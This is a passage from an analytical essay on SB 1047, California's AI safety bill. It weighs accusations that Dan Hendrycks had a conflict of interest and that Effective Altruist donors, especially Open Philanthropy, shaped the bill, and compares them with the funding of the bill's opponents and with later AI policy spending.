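Neither the denial nor the divestment reduced Hendrycks's influence, since he remained an adviser to Gray Swan and the director of CAIS. But he didn't need SB 1047 to influence how AI is tested. He was the lead author of MMLU, a test that AI companies used for years to compare their language models, though no law required it. Experts who design good tests tend to shape standards. Someone who thinks Hendrycks exaggerates the dangers of AI has reason to worry about that, but the worry is about his views and would be the same if he had never owned shares in any company.

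### Two readings of the divestment

Gray Swan published its statement six days after the date on Gorrell's article. Hendrycks also announced his decision to give up his stake on X, and Goldman described it as a response to the criticism. CAIS does not appear to have made its own statement. In its statement, Gray Swan didn't give the stake's value or say whether Hendrycks would sell the shares, give them away or return them to the company. The timing mattered because the full Assembly had yet to vote on the bill. The legislature moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026 only after he had said he would give up his stake.

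In a post that survives in an aggregator's copy, Solana described the divestment as safety advocates "admitting their conflict of interest".

Alexander saw the divestment as proof of good character. Writing on Astral Codex Ten after the veto, he said that Hendrycks had a reputation for being "incorruptible" and had given away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" tried to use it to discredit his lobbying. After readers questioned this claim, Alexander acknowledged in a footnote that he had the money wrong. The Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity that Hendrycks says he turned down in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he advises on safety.

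The two decisions also had different causes. TIME's 2023 profile *Dan Hendrycks* reported that he held no xAI equity and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. He had therefore refused the larger sum well before anyone criticised him over Gray Swan. This makes a better case for his character than the version Alexander first gave, because nobody was pressuring him at the time. It also raises the question of why, if he could see that equity in xAI would compromise him, he kept his stake in Gray Swan while campaigning for SB 1047.

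Some of Alexander's readers were unpersuaded. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one objected to the word "trolls", arguing that the critics might simply have been pointing out a real conflict of interest. Another wrote that Hendrycks had divested only after being "caught with his hand in the cookie jar".

The first reader's argument is stronger than Alexander's. A conflict of interest depends on a person's position, not their motives, and for several months Hendrycks promoted a bill that could have raised the value of his own company. Solana was right that this was a conflict. The cookie jar comparison is unfair, though, because it implies that Hendrycks was after the money, and the evidence points the other way. He gave up the stake within days, while the bill still had a good chance of passing, and kept promoting the bill afterwards. When he later became an adviser to Scale AI, which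 supplies training data to AI developers, he told Goldman that he had no equity in the company and that the job paid $12 a year. His xAI job had paid $1 a year.

Critics of the article also complained about what it left out. X lets users propose notes adding context to posts, and Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024) preserves one from 19 July about a piece that "solely focuses on the conflicts of interest from one side". The archive doesn't identify the piece, but the date and wording fit Gorrell's. The note's writer ticked the box for missing context but not the one for factual error, and named Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as opponents of the bill with money at stake. Alexander's post quotes a similar complaint about Fei-Fei Li, who attacked the bill in *Fortune* without mentioning there that she had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen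 Horowitz.

Other people's interests don't cancel out Hendrycks's, and an article about one person's conflict need not list everyone else's. Still, Solana's job at Founders Fund gave Pirate Wires a reason to raise the subject, and Gorrell's article doesn't mention the job.

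## The claim that Effective Altruist money shaped SB 1047

A month after Gorrell's article about one man's shares, Pirate Wires published a bigger accusation, that Effective Altruists had shaped the bill through their money and their long relationship with its author, Scott Wiener. Dean W. Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* tries to explain why Wiener kept defending the bill when, in Ball's view, almost everyone else opposed it. Ball wrote it in the second half of August 2024, after former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had come out against the bill and before the Assembly voted.

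Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, according to a Lawfare podcast about the veto. He also wrote a newsletter called Hyperdimensional. According to Ball's *Biography*, he later worked as a senior adviser in the White House science office, where he was the main staff drafter of the government's AI Action Plan. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI to run a new team called Strategic Futures. The job covers the company's AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years before he joined.

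Ball wrote that after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, politicians decided they had to do something about AI. Almost all the groups then working on AI policy were run by doomers and funded by EA donors, he wrote, and legislators listened to them "if only because they were the only ones who showed up". The US Senate later heard from more than 150 people with a wide range of views, and calmed down. In Sacramento, Wiener turned to CAIS, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Ball claimed that CAIS drafted the bill "in all but name", the same overstatement that Gorrell had made. Wiener had also worked for years on housing policy with a group that Open Philanthropy funded. Ball concluded that this influence was one reason Wiener stuck with a bill that nearly everyone outside EA opposed. The other was that California's legislators saw themselves as regulators for the whole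 country.

Ball took for granted that SB 1047 was a bad bill, as he had argued in May in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*. There he objected to the perjury clause and to the new regulator's power to write jury instructions for perjury trials. The August amendments removed both the regulator and the perjury penalty before his Pirate Wires article came out, but Ball mentioned only "many revisions" and wrote that the bill's "basic structure remains the same".

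### The donor behind the early policy groups

Ball was broadly right that one donor had paid for much of the early work on AI policy. Politico had reported this in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. The three senators leading the majority's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation in 2023 alone.

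Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But in August 2022 Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it added that it valued "ideological diversity".

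Ball thought the donor was bringing too much regulation, but the critics Politico quoted had nearly the opposite complaint. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias and misinformation, and that a licensing scheme would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

The money also had limits. Ball named the Center for AI Policy as part of the network, but its director, Jason Green-Lowe, later wrote that the center couldn't get funding from the field's traditional donors and would have to close within 30 days unless it found others.

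Washington is a difficult case for Ball's argument. Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for staff inside Senate offices, which goes well beyond anything he described in Sacramento, yet he praised the Senate for concluding in May 2024 that it shouldn't rush into onerous rules. If money had decided the matter, Congress should have given in first. Ball's answer was that senators had also listened to sceptics such as Andrew Ng, but Wiener had listened to Ng too. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Ng had spoken to Wiener and given him feedback, though Ng felt that later changes didn't meet his concerns. Wiener then accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions in August.

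### The grants

Ball followed the money to two organisations, CAIS and the housing group California YIMBY (short for "yes in my backyard"). Open Philanthropy's published grants to them up to the end of 2023 include these:

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS | November 2022 | $5,160,000 |
| CAIS (philosophy fellowship and prizes) | February 2023 | $1,433,000 |
| CAIS | April 2023 | $4,025,729 |
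| CAIS ("exit grant") | October 2023 | $1,866,559 |
| California YIMBY | April 2018 | $500,000 |
| California YIMBY | August 2018 | $350,000 |
| California YIMBY | April 2019 | $2,000,000 |
| California YIMBY | June 2021 | $2,600,000 |
| California YIMBY | 2023 | $3,000,000 |

The grants to CAIS add up to about $12.5 million, so Ball's figure was a little low. Most of this was general support, which Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* justified by citing the group's technical research and its work to build the field. All four grants went to CAIS, not the Action Fund, though Ball, like Friedman, conflated the two.

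Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes the last grant as an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of running costs. Open Philanthropy was therefore already ending its support when Wiener introduced SB 1047 four months later, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a donor steering a bill through a favoured charity. The money did last, though, until roughly the time of the veto.

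The Action Fund was very small. In 2023 it had revenue of $718,870, spending of $139,139 and a staff of two, according to Cause IQ, which summarises the tax filings of American nonprofits. Those totals don't identify the donors, so Friedman's statement that most of the Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy remains undocumented. It could well be true, since CAIS may have passed some money on and Open Philanthropy knew how to fund lobbying. It had made its early grants to California YIMBY through a social welfare organisation, the same legal type as the Action Fund.

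Either way, $10 million is the wrong figure for judging donors' influence on the drafting of SB 1047, because the group that sponsored the bill had spent less than $140,000 by the end of 2023. Ball could fairly answer that the larger sum built the organisation whose expertise Wiener wanted. In that case, the donors made some experts available, but Wiener still had to decide that he wanted their advice.

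### Housing money and AI salons

Ball understated Open Philanthropy's funding of California YIMBY, which weakened his own case. He wrote that the group had received $500,000 by the time it sponsored SB 10, a housing bill by Wiener that became law in 2021. He seems to have counted only the first grant. The total was $2.85 million before 2021, and a June 2021 grant raised it to $5.45 million.

The link was bigger than Ball thought, but it was between a donor and a housing group. Open Philanthropy's *California YIMBY — General Support (2019)* justified the spending by arguing that high rents were driving poverty in California, and estimated that each new coastal home had a social value in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI was not part of its reasoning. For the housing money to have affected SB 1047, somebody would have had to use the goodwill it earned to influence the bill, perhaps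 by making an introduction or calling in a favour. That's possible, but Ball named nobody who did.

Supporters give a different account of how Wiener took up the subject. Astral Codex Ten quotes a New York Times report that he got the idea from "A.I. salons" he attended in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers discussed the future of the technology. Alexander adds that a former girlfriend of his once explained AI risk to a state senator, evidently Wiener, and heard months later that he had taken it seriously.

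This account supports Ball more than it first appears to. People with broadly EA ideas probably did help persuade Wiener, since a San Francisco salon on the future of AI is a very likely place to meet an effective altruist, and Alexander's anecdote comes from the same social world. But they did so by talking to him, which doesn't require a grant and is how most people influence politicians.

The other half of Ball's explanation holds up better. He quoted Wiener's own post about net neutrality: "Congress won't act. It's why we handle tech regulation in CA." Wiener said much the same to the journalist Garrison Lovely, whose article *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) reported that he would prefer "one strong federal law" but doubted Congress would pass one. Someone working on the bill told Lovely that Wiener had lost political partners over it, and "actually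 thinks the risks are real". The source was anonymous and on Wiener's side, but if Wiener does believe that the risks are real and that Congress won't address them, he had enough reason to pursue the bill without a donor's influence.

### Who was for the bill and who was against it

Ball's long list of opponents was mostly accurate. It included Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, along with hundreds of other academics. It also included venture capitalists, startup founders, big technology companies and the congressional Democrats Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. Some critics had no investment to protect. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, told Goldman that he shared the aim of making developers more accountable, but thought the bill overlooked public bodies and groups of researchers who train models together. Ball had reason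 to complain that Wiener dismissed such people as the "loudest voices".

He was much less accurate about the supporters, whom he described as the EA community plus a "handful of academics", including Hinton and Bengio, and a few startups. The Senate had already passed the bill with one vote against. Alexander joked that one of its sponsors, the economic campaign group Economic Security California Action, "isn't part of our conspiracy". Anthropic had sent Wiener a letter offering support if he made extensive changes. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that colleagues who worked on safety "seem broadly supportive".

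Much of the support became visible only around the time of Ball's article or after it. Anthropic wrote to Newsom in late August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk endorsed the bill a few days later. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15, and the Senate approved the final version 29 to 9. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that by the time of the veto, scientists, actors, unions and AI workers, including employees of the leading labs, were asking Newsom to sign.

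Public opinion also leaned towards the bill. Opponents had released a poll with heavily loaded wording, so the two sides agreed on a fair question, and Californians then supported the bill by 62% to 25%, Astral Codex Ten reported after the veto. Support was strong among Democrats, Republicans and tech workers. Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047 until the pollster described it, so the result is weak evidence of support for the bill's details. It is still decent evidence that a senator could back such a law without defying his voters.

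Some of the supporters do mix with effective altruists or share their worries, and Ball could reply that many do. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, made the same point in July when he dismissed a list of EA-affiliated organisations behind the bill as "EA just doing EA things". But if the EA community includes everyone who fears a catastrophe from AI, then the claim that nobody outside it supported a bill to prevent one is nearly true by definition.

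### The opponents' money

Supporters of the bill made a similar argument about its opponents. Lovely, whose article is openly hostile to the industry, focused on Andreessen Horowitz. The firm presented itself as the defender of "little tech" although it had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and the bill's $100 million threshold was far more than a small startup could spend. Li, whose company the firm backed, had repeated some of its claims. Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from big technology companies and venture capitalists, and her daughter worked on Google's legal team.

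Alexander suspected that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 to return a favour to Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to the 2021 campaign against the governor's recall and had apparently lobbied against the bill. He admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway cared. His explanation has the same weakness as Ball's housing story, because nobody has shown that gratitude influenced Newsom's decision.

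The opponents had a more direct financial interest in the outcome than the donors did. Google and Meta would have had to obey the law and pay for its tests and audits, whereas Open Philanthropy stood to earn nothing from it. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic makes little difference, because the bill would have burdened Anthropic too, and he had told Politico that any returns would go back into philanthropy. These interests don't settle whether the bill was good. Ng could be right that its terms were too vague even if every investor who agreed with him was only protecting his investments.

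Both sides have since raised far larger sums. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that opposes strict AI rules, claims to have raised $125 million. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI oversight, says it has raised $80 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million of that, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

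### Ball's "long-term friend"

In Pirate Wires, Ball called AI doomers "structurally power-seeking", a phrase he took from an OpenAI employee's post on the rationalist forum LessWrong. He also said they would probably threaten "technology as a whole" for some time. After the veto, however, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the AI safety movement was "a long-term friend of anyone who wants to see positive technological transformation". He said its members were generally pro-science and sceptical of massive state intervention in the economy.

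Ball said he had written this consistently, which is an exaggeration if the Pirate Wires article counts. His side had just defeated SB 1047, and he worried about what the bill's supporters would do next. Late in the debate, Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred actors to support the bill, and Ball thought many of them just disliked AI. He feared that safety advocates would now ally with unions and other critics of technology in a much broader campaign. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces instead, such as audits, whistleblower protection, and transparency. SB 53 later took up the last two.

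If the friendlier description is right, and SB 1047's supporters generally like technology and distrust state power, then donor money explains less of their support. They presumably thought the danger was serious enough to justify an exception. In October 2026, Ball himself told an audience at Harvard that AI security incidents would grow worse and that much of AI governance would be "built in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

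### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a much larger claim in November 2025. He said that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires had spent $1 billion manufacturing the public's distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he based this on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy. His argument resembles Ball's, but there is no evidence that he got it from Pirate Wires. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* does cite Ball's article, as documentation of how the movement had fallen out of step with the country.

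Sacks overstated his source when he called Weiss-Blatt's figure "propaganda money", because it covers money for studying existential risk as well as for reducing it. Open Philanthropy replied that it funds "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, made a sharper objection. He told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, supports him. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the foundation found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI. If donors did spend $1 billion on teaching Americans to fear extinction, the spending had little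 effect.

Sacks's charge of paid persuasion has become more accurate since he made it. By the spring of 2026, AI safety groups were sponsoring YouTube videos and training content creators, and one eight-week fellowship required members to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, planned to spend $100,000 a month on such projects. The groups do this fairly openly, and the amount is small compared with the budgets of the political groups on either side.

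By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were also asking for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, backed by Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, and in November he proposed a law to pace the development of the most powerful models. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported that December in *AI leaders beg*. He meant that large companies were using regulation to keep out competitors. Companies do try this, and Anthropic could bear the cost of new rules more easily than a startup. But this accusation differs from the one about EA donors, and it doesn't fit SB 1047 well, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed that bill.
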